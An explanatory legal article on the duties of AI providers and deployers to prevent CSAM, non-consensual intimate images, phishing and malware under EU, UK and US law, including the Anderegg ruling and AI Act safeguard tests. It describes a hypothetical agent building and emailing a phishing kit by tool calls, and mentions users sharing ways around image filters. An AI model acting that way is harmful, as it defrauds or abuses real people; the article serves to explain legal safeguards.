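# Content-safety duties for AI agents: child abuse material, phishing, malware and other unlawful content

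## What are content-safety duties, and whom do they bind?

Content-safety duties are legal and contractual obligations to keep AI systems from making or spreading unlawful material. The best-known examples of such material are child sexual abuse material (CSAM), sexual images of real people made without their consent, phishing messages and malware. The company that trains a model, the business that deploys it, the person who types the request and the website where the result appears each have their own duties.

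Legislators wrote many of the older rules for people who publish material and for websites that host what others publish. An AI system fits neither description well. It composes new material for a user who may never share it, and with the right software it can also publish that material itself.

### Generating, distributing and assisting

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, an email account or a code runner. Each action the agent takes through a tool is a tool call. A chatbot without tools returns text, and the reader decides what happens next. IBM's *What is tool calling?* explains that tool calling lets a model query databases, fetch current information and execute functions in outside systems. Agents are already ordinary products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of what developers disclose about their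 systems, documents 30 of the most widely used.

Suppose a housing association has to warn its tenants that the water will be off on Thursday. An employee asks an agent to write a notice, build a web page for it and email it to the tenant list. The agent drafts the text and the code for the page, then puts the page online with one tool call and sends the emails with a few hundred more.

The job is lawful, but it includes acts that the law often treats separately. The agent generates content when it drafts the notice and codes the page, and distributes that content when it puts the page online and sends the emails. If the employee had asked only for advice on the wording, or for a small program that fills names into an email, and then done the rest by hand, the agent would have been assisting, which means helping someone else to generate or distribute content.

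Now suppose the notice tells tenants their water bill is overdue, and the page copies the utility's login screen to collect passwords. The same sequence of tool calls now produces a phishing kit and sends it to victims. A chatbot without tools could have written the text, but a person would still have had to register the site and send the mail.

The difference between doing harm and helping someone else do it also matters morally. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document that the AI company Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models in training, Askell and Carlsmith rank direct harms as generally worse than harms that come about through another person's free choice. They compare this to a locksmith, who is more culpable for breaking into a house than for teaching a lockpicking class to a future burglar. They also hold a model to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what someone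 instructs it to do. By the locksmith comparison, tool calls can make an agent more culpable, because an agent that sends a fraudulent email causes harm directly instead of only helping someone else cause it.

### The parties

The European Union's AI Act defines the two most useful labels, provider and deployer, and Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a federal regulator, repeats them in its guidance. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

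In the water notice example, the laboratory that trained the underlying model is the model's provider. A software firm that built an office assistant on that model and sells it under its own brand is also a provider, because the definition depends on whose name is on the product. The housing association is the deployer, and its employee is the end user. Other services carry the output, here a web host and an email company, and in other cases a social network.

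One company can hold several of these roles, and the terms vary between documents. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six main categories of actor in the Act's definitions. "Operator" is especially easy to misread. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the Act uses it as an umbrella term for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Askell and Carlsmith use it for a business or individual that accesses Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, usually to build a product.

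Under the Act's exception for personal use, someone who runs a "nudification" app at home on a colleague's photograph is not a deployer. The Act's rules on use therefore do not apply to that person, although criminal law may. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* also does not change the separate EU rules on when hosts and other intermediaries are liable for what they carry.

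British law has had the opposite gap, because its duties have applied mostly to distribution. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services within its scope to run systems that protect users from illegal content, as Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act*, written for the House of Commons Library. The Act applies mainly to search services and services on which people share things with one another. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the regulator treats an AI-generated post on a social network like a post by a human. But a chatbot falls outside the Act if it talks only to its own user, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

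That mattered in early 2026, when people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, the social network where the images circulated, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. According to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, the scandal led ministers to seek powers to bring chatbots clearly within the Act. The UK government (2026) announced an amendment in February, and Parliament granted the power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

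Ministers have not yet used it. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened a consultation on 8 December that runs until 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow later in 2027 (*Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). The consultation covers image, video and audio generators, as well as "tools that act on a user's behalf", which fairly describes agents. Services in scope would have to assess the risk that they produce illegal content and take steps to reduce it. Ofcom could fine a company that fails to do so up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

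### Three sources of duty

Criminal law punishes people, and in many countries companies, for what they have done. An AI agent cannot be a defendant because software has no legal personality. Courts usually consider what the defendant knew or intended, which can be hard to establish when an agent did the work, because the person may have given it one vague instruction and never looked at the many steps it took.

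Regulation requires safeguards, and a company can breach it before any victim comes forward. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act, one on AI systems that generate or manipulate non-consensual intimate material and one on systems that do the same with CSAM. They took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A provider breaks them by marketing a system that is intended for such output, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The bans also cover free and open-source systems, most of which are otherwise exempt from the AI Act. Criminal law still applies, so one act can lead to both regulatory and criminal sanctions, subject to the principle that nobody should be punished twice for the same conduct.

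Contract is the third source of these duties, and the one most users meet first. A provider's usage policy sets out what customers may not do with its systems, and the provider can refuse a request or end the service without waiting for a court. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* bars customers from using agents to build websites that mimic legitimate ones, generate content that leads to phishing or fraud, or install malware without authorisation. Askell and Carlsmith note that businesses building on Claude also take on responsibility for appropriate use within their own platforms when they accept the policy, and OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* applies the company's child-safety rules to developers who build applications on its models.

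Providers can use contracts to forbid things that no statute does, and they can do so quickly. But contracts depend on a continuing relationship. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter), the provider has no service to withdraw.

These sources overlap unevenly, as the fake water bill shows. Whoever ordered it has probably committed fraud. The order also breaches the usage policy, and the customer could lose their account. The EU's two new bans do not apply, because they cover only sexual material.

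### When purpose matters

Some prohibitions apply to the content itself, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the clearest case. Legal systems define CSAM differently, and whether an image made entirely by AI counts is a separate question. Where material meets the definition, a good reason for wanting it is no excuse, with narrow exceptions. The European Union provides one where national law recognises a "without right" defence, for example for authorities investigating crime or for legitimate red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system produce prohibited output to find its weaknesses. A tester's legal position can therefore differ between member states.

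Providers may set even stricter rules. Askell and Carlsmith imagine a business customer that tells Claude to write sexual material involving minors because it needs the text to train software that detects CSAM. They want Claude to refuse even though the reason looks legitimate. The ban on generating CSAM is one of a handful of "hard constraints" in their document that no instruction or argument can override.

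Even under a content-based prohibition, some parties are not liable for accidents. The EU bans a deployer's use of a system only where the deployer's purpose is to make the forbidden material, so a deployer that generates it accidentally does not breach the ban. But a good reason for wanting CSAM would not normally excuse a deployer that set out to make it.

The EU ban on non-consensual intimate material covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. It does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. Whether a realistic depiction is banned therefore depends on consent, which cannot be determined from the image alone.

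With phishing and malware, much depends on intent and authorisation. Many companies train their staff by sending them imitation phishing emails, and a good imitation uses the same words as a real one. Organisations hire penetration testers to attack their own systems, using code that would be a crime to run on a stranger's network. Lawyers and engineers call such material dual-use. This is why Anthropic's rule on installing malware includes the words "without authorization", while its hard constraint on CSAM has no such qualifier.

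A model can rarely check a user's claim to be authorised. Askell and Carlsmith suggest imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the reply that works best as a policy for all of them. Some requests are harmless enough to answer even if most senders intend harm, while others are so dangerous that one malicious sender in a million is reason to decline. For the most severe harms, the purpose doesn't matter, and the list of hard constraints includes malicious code that could do significant damage as well as CSAM.

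The remaining illegal content varies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) forbid using its services for terrorism or violence, weapons development and illicit goods, among other things, and the British consultation adds content that encourages suicide. Context often matters here too, since a historian and a terrorist recruiter may want the same leaflet.

### Classifiers and their errors

How much software can do depends on whether a duty concerns content or purpose. A service can detect known CSAM by hash matching, which compares a file's compact fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of illegal files. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* points companies to such lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and to a commercial tool from the child-protection organisation Thorn. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on any list, so for new material a service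 needs a classifier, a model that scores how likely content is to belong to a given category. Thorn's tool includes classifiers for new images and for signs of grooming.

A classifier can wrongly flag lawful content (a false positive) or let prohibited content through (a false negative). Whoever runs the classifier sets the score at which it acts. For a given classifier, a stricter setting generally means fewer false negatives but more false positives.

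When prohibited material is rare, most of what a classifier flags can be lawful. In an invented example, agents draft a million emails, of which 200 are phishing, and a classifier catches 90% of the phishing emails and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 180 phishing emails and misses 20, but it also flags 9,998 lawful ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged emails are phishing.

Better training can reduce those numbers, but a classifier still cannot determine whether the woman in a photograph agreed to the picture, or whether a company ordered the attack on its own network, because the file does not contain that information. For AI systems intended to make intimate images, the EU therefore expects providers to build in a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent.

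## Which sexual material involving children is illegal when AI made it?

Sexual images of real children are illegal in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, whether a camera or an AI model produced them. The laws differ on images of children who do not exist. British law bans most of these. EU law requires member states to ban realistic ones, but lets them exempt some private use. In the United States, legality depends on whether the image is obscene and what the person did with it. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not prosecute a man merely for keeping obscene AI-generated images at home.

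### The American definition

Federal statutes still call CSAM "child pornography". The definition, in 18 U.S.C. 2256(8), covers visual depictions of sexually explicit conduct, including computer-generated ones, and has three limbs:

- Limb A covers images whose production involved a real minor engaging in the conduct.
- Limb B covers digital or computer-generated images that are, or are "indistinguishable from", images of a minor engaging in the conduct.
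- Limb C covers images that someone created, adapted or modified so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in the conduct.

A minor is anyone under 18. An image is "indistinguishable" if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor; drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings do not meet this definition. A minor is "identifiable" if people could recognise the child from a face, a likeness or another distinguishing feature such as a birthmark. Prosecutors do not have to prove the child's name. Limb C therefore covers using AI to put a classmate's face on a sexual image, while a photorealistic sexual image of no particular child comes under limb B.

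Limb B is constitutionally the weakest of the three because of a line of Supreme Court cases. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a full copy of the August ruling, describes them. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court allowed states to ban the sale of CSAM even when it is not obscene, reasoning that making it abuses a child and circulating it adds to the harm. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court let states punish people for possessing CSAM at home, to destroy the market for it.

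Congress went further in 1996 and banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It reasoned that *Ferber* was based on the harm to children used in production, and no children are used to make a wholly virtual image. The ban also made no exception for works with artistic value, and the Court noted that it could cover mainstream films such as *Traffic* and *American Beauty*.

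The Court did not rule on altered pictures of real children, because nobody had challenged that part of the law. But it said that these pictures "implicate the interests of real children", and several federal appeals courts have since upheld convictions based on such pictures.

Congress tried again with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from" in limb B. The Act also gave defendants facing most child pornography charges a defence if they can prove that nobody used an actual minor to make the image. The defence does not apply to altered images of identifiable minors, but it makes limb B much weaker against wholly synthetic images.

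Prosecutors have another statute for those images, 18 U.S.C. 1466A, which the PROTECT Act also created. It bans producing, distributing, receiving or possessing an obscene visual depiction "of any kind", including a drawing or cartoon, that shows a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The minor does not have to exist. Under the Supreme Court's test, a work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, it depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Another part of section 1466A covers a list of graphic acts and requires only that the work lack serious value.

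Both statutes cover only visual material. Text can still be criminal under general obscenity law. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), the Fourth Circuit upheld convictions for obscene cartoons and for obscene emails that contained only words.

### United States v. Anderegg

In October 2023 Meta reported an Instagram user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The user had apparently sent AI-generated sexual images of children to a minor's account. Lee (2026) writes in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* that police linked the account to Anderegg, a software engineer with a background in AI. According to the government, he had installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it make explicit images, and produced hundreds of images. The appeals court had to assume that the allegations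 were true.

Prosecutors brought four charges under section 1466A: producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to a minor under 16, and possessing them. The district court dismissed only the possession charge. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal.

The dismissal relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), a case about obscene films that police found in a man's home. The Supreme Court held that states have broad power to regulate obscenity but may not punish someone merely for possessing it privately at home.

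The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's case involved interstate commerce, since his laptop had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. The judges replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The district court had written in 2025 that if the interstate commerce argument were enough, "Stanley would be a dead letter" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*). The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscenity involving adults. The judges disagreed, because the decision had depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

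The remaining question was whether virtual images should be an exception, as images of real children are under *Osborne*. The government argued that offenders could use virtual images to groom children, that the images could normalise abuse, that a ban would shrink the market for real CSAM, and that investigators could no longer tell real images from synthetic ones. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002. It had left room for the government to show "a significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and child abuse, but the judges found that the government had only repeated its old arguments. They followed the precedent, though they admitted to "some misgivings".

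The ruling protects only the possession, at home, of obscene images that depict no actual child. The government had conceded that nobody could link Anderegg's images to an actual child. Section 1466A remains in force because the court found it unconstitutional only as applied to these facts. The decision binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

The other three charges against Anderegg remain. A person who generates such an image at home can therefore be prosecuted for producing it, though not for keeping it. Distributing it is still a crime, and earlier Supreme Court decisions allow Congress to ban importing obscene material or moving it across state lines, even for private use. The ruling also doesn't protect anyone whose images show a real child's face.

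It would probably not help a company that runs an image generator or AI agent as an online service either. Anderegg allegedly ran the model on his own machine, while an online service makes the image on the company's servers and sends it to the user. *Stanley* does not give anyone a right to supply obscene material to others.

Juries and courts elsewhere have continued to convict. In June 2026, a federal jury in Springfield, Missouri, found a man guilty of receiving child pornography and of using an AI website to produce obscene images of celebrities as minors (U.S. Department of Justice, *Jury Convicts Springfield Man*, 2026). The Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images, holding that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional (opinion filed with the U.S. Supreme Court by the defendant's lawyers, 2026).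 The ruling does not directly contradict *Anderegg*, since receiving an image is a different act from possessing it. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Hall and Carpenter asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction.

Two of the three *Anderegg* judges added that lower courts would benefit from the Supreme Court's guidance if an appropriate case arose. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) that the Court needs to clarify how obscenity and child pornography law apply to generative AI. The government normally has 90 days to petition the Court, and that period ended on 23 November unless the government sought a rehearing or an extension. No petition appears to have been reported by early December.

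### Photographs, drawings and manuals in British law

Under British law, whether an image is illegal depends first on what it looks like. The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to take, make or distribute an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child (anyone under 18), and a separate statute covers possession. A pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph, whether made by computer graphics or any other means. If the predominant impression is that the person shown is a child, the law treats the image as showing a child, so the Act covers a photorealistic picture of an invented child. "Indecent" is also a lower standard than the American "obscene", because the jury asks only whether the image offends recognised standards of propriety.

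The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers images that do not look like photographs, such as drawings and cartoons. It bans possession of a "prohibited image" of a child, including an imaginary child. A prohibited image must be pornographic, and it must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. It must also either focus on the child's genital or anal region or show one of the sexual acts listed in the Act. The Act exempts images from films that the British film classification board has approved. A drawing derived from an indecent photograph, for example by tracing it, falls under the stricter 1978 Act instead.

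Neither law covers text, so a sexual story about an invented child is not CSAM in Britain, although publishing it could breach the Obscene Publications Act 1959. But possessing any item that contains advice or guidance about sexually abusing children has been an offence since 2015. The government calls such an item a "paedophile manual".

That offence's definition of abuse included making indecent photographs of children but not pseudo-photographs, so a guide to generating CSAM with an AI model could fall outside it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, found two such guides in circulation in 2023, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet. The 2026 Act widens the offence to cover guidance on making pseudo-photographs and prohibited images. Possessing such a guide can therefore be a crime even if the owner never makes an image, and the wording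 doesn't distinguish between guides written by people and those written by chatbots.

### Britain's image-generator offence

The same Act targets the software. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 concerning "CSA image-generators", where CSA stands for child sexual abuse. A person commits it by doing any of the following:

- making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of," CSA images;
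- possessing a thing that someone has made or adapted for that use;
- supplying such a thing, or offering to supply it.

A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so it can cover a complete AI model, a small add-on file that changes what a model can generate, or a website that runs the model for its customers. CSA images include indecent photographs, pseudo-photographs and most prohibited images, so a generator that makes only cartoons can qualify. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

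People accused of possessing, supplying or offering a generator have a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect. This defence does not cover making or adapting one. People accused of possession also have a defence if they received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Further defences cover crime prevention, the intelligence services and the regulator Ofcom.

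Online services have a separate protection. A website that stores a user's file does not commit the offence if it did not know the file was an image-generator and, once it finds out, promptly removes the file or blocks access to it. This matters for sites where people share models, because a host cannot easily tell from a model's file what images the model will produce.

Both companies and individuals can commit the offence, as the law firm Osborne Clarke confirms in its summary, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). A director or manager who consents to or connives in the company's offence is also personally guilty.

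The government states in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models specifically to make CSAM. The section contains no exemption for developers, and neither "optimise" nor "specifically" appears in it. The phrase "for use for" protects ordinary developers because it most naturally refers to the purpose of the thing, and a general image model that some people misuse was not made for creating CSA images.

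The protection is less certain for a company whose product serves several purposes. Suppose a firm sells an add-on for making explicit images of any kind, and learns that many buyers use it to depict children. The section does not require CSA images to be the product's only or main purpose, and once the firm has cause to suspect this use, it can no longer rely on ignorance as a defence for supplying the product. A court would have to decide whether the add-on was made "for" that use, and the factsheet would not bind the court.

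No court can do so until section 72 is in force, and section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* leaves the start date to government regulations. Some parts of the Act took effect on 29 June, according to another law firm's briefing, DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). But the official online text of the Act still marked section 72 as "prospective" on 25 August. No order bringing it into force appears to have followed, though the images these models make are already illegal.

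### The European directive and its revision

The EU sets minimum criminal rules, which each member state then writes into its own law. Article 2(c) of Directive 2011/93/EU defines "child pornography" in four parts:

1. material that visually depicts a child engaged in real or simulated sexually explicit conduct;
2. depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes;
3. equivalent material showing any person who appears to be a child;
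4. realistic images of a child engaged in sexually explicit conduct, or of a child's sexual organs, for primarily sexual purposes.

The last part of the definition covers photorealistic AI output but not obviously unrealistic cartoons, though member states may ban those themselves. The definition does not cover text because all four parts concern visual material.

Article 2(e) defines a "pornographic performance" as a live exhibition, including one over the internet, of a child engaged in sexually explicit conduct or of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. It has no equivalent of the "realistic images" part of Article 2(c). A child is a person under 18, and the 2024 proposal for a new directive keeps that definition, according to EU Monitor. An animated character is not a real person, so a live show by one would be hard to fit within Article 2(e), although a realistic recording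 of the show could come under Article 2(c).

The 2011 directive also contains an exception that resembles *Anderegg*. Article 5(8) lets a member state choose not to punish a person who produces realistic images and possesses them solely for private use. There must be no risk of dissemination, and the person must not have made the images using pornographic material that involves a real child or a person who appears to be one. The exception is wider than *Anderegg* in that it can excuse production as well as possession. But it might not cover an image made with an AI model trained on real abuse images.

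That exception was disputed during the revision. The European Parliament (2025) wanted the new directive to say that it covers CSAM however it was created, "including by using artificial intelligence". In *No Loopholes*, the charity IWF praised Parliament's "zero-tolerance stance" and urged the Council, which represents national governments, to criminalise the creation, possession and distribution of AI-generated CSAM without exceptions.

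EU negotiators reached a deal on 22 June 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026), the new offences include producing, possessing or disseminating instruction manuals for abuse, and maximum penalties for several existing crimes will rise. The deal also makes it a crime to design, adapt, distribute or supply AI systems for making CSAM, which the IWF (2026) welcomed. The Star's *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026) reported that designers of such systems could go to prison. The AI Act separately bans marketing these systems.

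The deal was provisional, and Parliament and the Council still had to approve it formally (The Brussels Times, *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines*). A directive changes criminal law only after member states pass their own legislation. Until then, national laws based on the 2011 directive continue to apply, including any private-use exceptions.

### Does material depicting no real child cause harm?

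Supporters of a full ban often point out that many images that look invented use real children. The British government notes in its factsheet that offenders train models on abuse imagery or on the likeness of a specific child, and that the IWF found a web page linking to models of 128 named victims. These cases are good reasons to ban altered images and the models that make them, but they do not show that an image made without any child's likeness is harmful.

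Training data makes the distinction less clear. The two concurring judges in *Anderegg* cite research that found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset for training image generators. They reason that if developers want real abuse images for training, demand for synthetic images could increase demand for real ones, which was the concern in *Osborne*. But a model can combine what it has learned about children from ordinary photographs with what it has learned about sex from images of adults. Whether the argument applies therefore depends on how the particular model was built, and the judges said the record was insufficient to evaluate it.

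Another argument for banning AI imagery is that offenders use it to groom and blackmail children, according to the British factsheet. But the Supreme Court held in 2002 that the government may not ban material for adults just because someone might show it to a child. Grooming and blackmail are already crimes, and so is sending obscene material to a minor, which is one of the charges Anderegg still faces.

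Lawmakers have been more confident than the research allows that looking at these images makes people more likely to abuse children. In its proposed text, reproduced by the European Parliament (2025), the European Commission called accessing CSAM "often the first step towards hands-on abuse", whether the images are real or merely realistic. The *Anderegg* judges looked at some of the literature and found it inconclusive. They cited a US Sentencing Commission report in which 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during their offence. That figure covers only people who were caught and convicted, and it cannot show whether the images caused the conduct. In an earlier report, the Sentencing Commission concluded that most research did not find that viewing child pornography causes sex offences in the absence of other risk factors.

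Synthetic images might instead replace real ones and so reduce abuse. The Supreme Court made a version of this argument in 2002, reasoning that few pornographers would risk prison by abusing real children if computer-made images would serve as well. But the Court was guessing about the market, and some offenders may want images precisely because the child is real, while others may collect both kinds.

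The argument that has gained most since 2002 is that AI-generated material hinders police work. Investigators may spend time searching for a child who does not exist instead of helping a real one. PoliticsHome quotes a campaigner for the British offence who counts among the victims any child whose real abuse goes unnoticed in "a sea of AI-generated material". Offenders can also make a photograph of real abuse look computer-generated, and a defendant can claim that a real image is synthetic. The volume was small at first. NAAG's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), from the US association of state attorneys general, counts about 4,700 reports flagged as involving AI among 36.2 million in 2023. The volume has since grown quickly. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

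The free-speech reply is that a government may not suppress lawful speech to make unlawful speech easier to catch. Otherwise it could ban almost anything that resembles a crime, including serious films and novels about abuse. But even in 2002, Justice Thomas, who voted to strike down the ban, suggested that a narrow restriction might be justified if technology ever made it impossible to prove that the children in real images were real.

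To check that condition, prosecutors could count the cases they dropped or lost because they could not prove the child was real, and police could measure the hours they spent trying to identify synthetic children. The American government would have a much stronger case with those figures than with the arguments it reused in *Anderegg*. The figures would not justify banning cartoons, because nobody mistakes cartoons for photographs. A ban on cartoons has to rest on the weaker evidence about behaviour, or on the moral view that such material is wrong in itself.

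### The definitions compared

| Material | US federal law | England and Wales | EU Directive 2011/93/EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual image of a real child | Illegal to make, share or possess, even at home | Illegal to make, share or possess | Member states must ban it |
| Altered image of a real child | Illegal if the child is identifiable | Illegal if indecent and either looks like a photograph or derives from one | Member states must ban it if realistic |
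| Realistic image of an invented child | Illegal to make, send or receive if obscene; *Anderegg* protects possession at home in three states | Illegal if indecent, including private possession | Member states must ban it, but may exempt some private production and possession |
| Drawing or cartoon of an invented child | Illegal to make, send or receive if obscene; the reasoning in *Anderegg* would probably protect possession at home | Illegal to possess if it is a "prohibited image" | Not covered unless realistic; national law may go further |
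| Text | Not child pornography; general obscenity law may apply | Not covered by the image offences; possessing guidance on abuse is illegal, and publishing obscene text may be | Not covered; the 2026 agreement adds an offence for abuse manuals |

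## When must a provider prevent its system from making illegal content?

Since 2 December 2026, providers in the European Union have had to prevent their systems from making non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Britain has made it a crime to supply tools for faking intimate images, and it plans wider duties for chatbots and agents. In the United States, federal law mostly requires platforms to remove intimate images after a victim complains, and the few duties to prevent such images come from the states.

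### What the EU bans

Both bans are in Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. Their wording comes from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Point (ba) bans non-consensual intimate material, including images, video and audio. Point (bb) bans CSAM, as defined in Directive 2011/93/EU.

Consent under point (ba) must be explicit, informed, freely given and specific to the new material. A woman's consent to pose for a nude photograph does not cover an AI video based on it. Small edits, such as brightening the photograph or replacing its background, do not need fresh consent under the ban because they expose no more of her body and do not change any sexual activity in the picture.

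The directive's definition of CSAM covers only visual material, but point (ba) also covers audio. A fake sexual recording in a real child's cloned voice would therefore probably fall under point (ba) instead of (bb).

Article 5(1a) then narrows both bans. A provider may not put a system on the market or into service in either of these cases:

- Making the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose.
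- The system's design, training, capabilities or user-facing functions make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

### The terms of the test

The AI Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documentation. So if a company advertises that its system can undress anyone in a photograph, a ban on doing so in its terms of service gives it little protection.

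"Reasonably foreseeable" covers uses that the provider does not want. The Act defines foreseeable misuse to include predictable human behaviour and interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. After the scandals of early 2026, few companies that sell photorealistic image generators could claim they did not expect sexual requests about real people. The amended article does not define "reproducible", but the word most naturally means that a user could get the same kind of result again, so a single image that nobody can recreate would not meet the test.

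"Significant technical modification" is not defined either. Rewording a request does not modify the system, while retraining a model on sexual images probably counts as significant. A ready-made add-on is harder to classify, since it may take only a few clicks to install but still change what the model can produce. An agent that writes and runs code might also carry out a complicated modification for a user with no technical skill. A court would have to decide whether "significant" describes the change to the system or the user's effort.

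The safeguards get the fullest explanation. In recital 12, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, the European Union lists measures that a provider could take:

- data cleaning, which removes unwanted material from the training data;
- refusal training, which teaches a model to decline prohibited requests;
- safe prompt design and output controls, which shape the model's instructions and limit what it returns;
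- runtime prompt guardrails, which check requests while the system is in use;
- content classification and filtering;
- usage restrictions;
- abuse detection, which looks for signs that people are misusing the system;
- notice and action, which lets people report forbidden material and requires the provider to respond.

Providers do not have to use every item, but their measures must be reasonable for the particular system. To be adequate under recital 12, the measures must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden output. Providers also have to allow for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards, unless those attempts involve significant technical modification.

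The first condition becomes more demanding over time, so a filter that is among the best available today may fall short in a year even if it still works as it did at launch. The second condition concerns results, so a company could adopt all eight measures and still fail if users easily obtain the material. The word "demonstrably" suggests that a provider needs test results to show a regulator, since a description of its filters would not prove that they work.

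Providers must keep correcting misuse after launch. A company that runs its system through a website can investigate reports and see how people got past the safeguards. Someone who releases an open-source system has less control over later copies. Recital 12 allows regulators to consider the method of release when deciding which corrections are reasonable.

### Applying the test

A purpose-built "nudification" app is the easiest case. If its provider markets it for undressing people without their knowledge, its intended purpose brings it within the ban, even if the provider adds a filter for celebrities. An app that makes intimate images only of consenting adults could be lawful if its provider can reliably collect and prove their consent. A ticked box saying "I have permission" would be weak evidence, because the user is the person most likely to lie. Consent cannot make an app for CSAM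 lawful. A virtual fitting room that shows shoppers in new clothes is outside the ban if it doesn't expose intimate parts.

A general image model with filters is harder to judge. Its provider does not intend it to make forbidden material, but such material is foreseeable if the model can draw realistic people and has learned what naked bodies look like. Whether the provider complies therefore depends on its safeguards. One failure does not prove that they are inadequate. If users publicly share a simple way around the filter and the provider leaves it open for months, the case against the provider becomes much stronger, because the article also requires providers to correct misuse that people observe or report.

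Suppose a software firm sells an office agent that has no image model of its own and sends image requests by tool call to another company's service. An employee uploads a colleague's photograph and asks for a sexual picture of her. The image service is itself an AI system, so its provider has to meet the test. The software firm probably does too, because the ban covers systems whose capabilities or user-facing functions lead to the material, and the employee gets the picture from the agent. The firm could argue that the other company's model generated the picture, and no court has yet had a chance to decide the point.

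The firm would be unwise to rely entirely on the image service's filters, because the agent may be the only system that received the whole conversation, including the part where the employee said who the woman was. By the time the request reaches the image service, the agent may have rewritten it as a short description with a photograph attached. But the image service can control the model directly and check each picture before returning it. Reasonable safeguards might therefore focus on the request for the agent and on the picture for the image service.

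The software firm has a better defence if the employee connected an obscure image tool the firm had never heard of. But foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems, so a firm that invites users to connect any tool should expect some to connect a harmful one.

Recital 12 states that the bans should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images. A laboratory can therefore keep improving how its model draws the human body, as long as the systems it releases have adequate safeguards.

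### When nobody intended the result

Suppose a clothing shop asks an agent for fifty pictures of its staff in new swimwear, and the agent posts them on the shop's website. In one picture, the image model has removed an employee's swimsuit. The shop is the deployer, and its purpose was to advertise clothes, so it has not broken the ban. Recital 12 excludes accidental generation from the ban, even where the provider failed to build in the safeguards it should have had.

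The provider may be liable instead. If ordinary swimwear requests regularly produce such pictures, the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, and a system that does not check its output for nudity would be unlikely to pass the test. If the picture was a fluke that nobody can reproduce, and the system had good safeguards, neither company has broken the ban.

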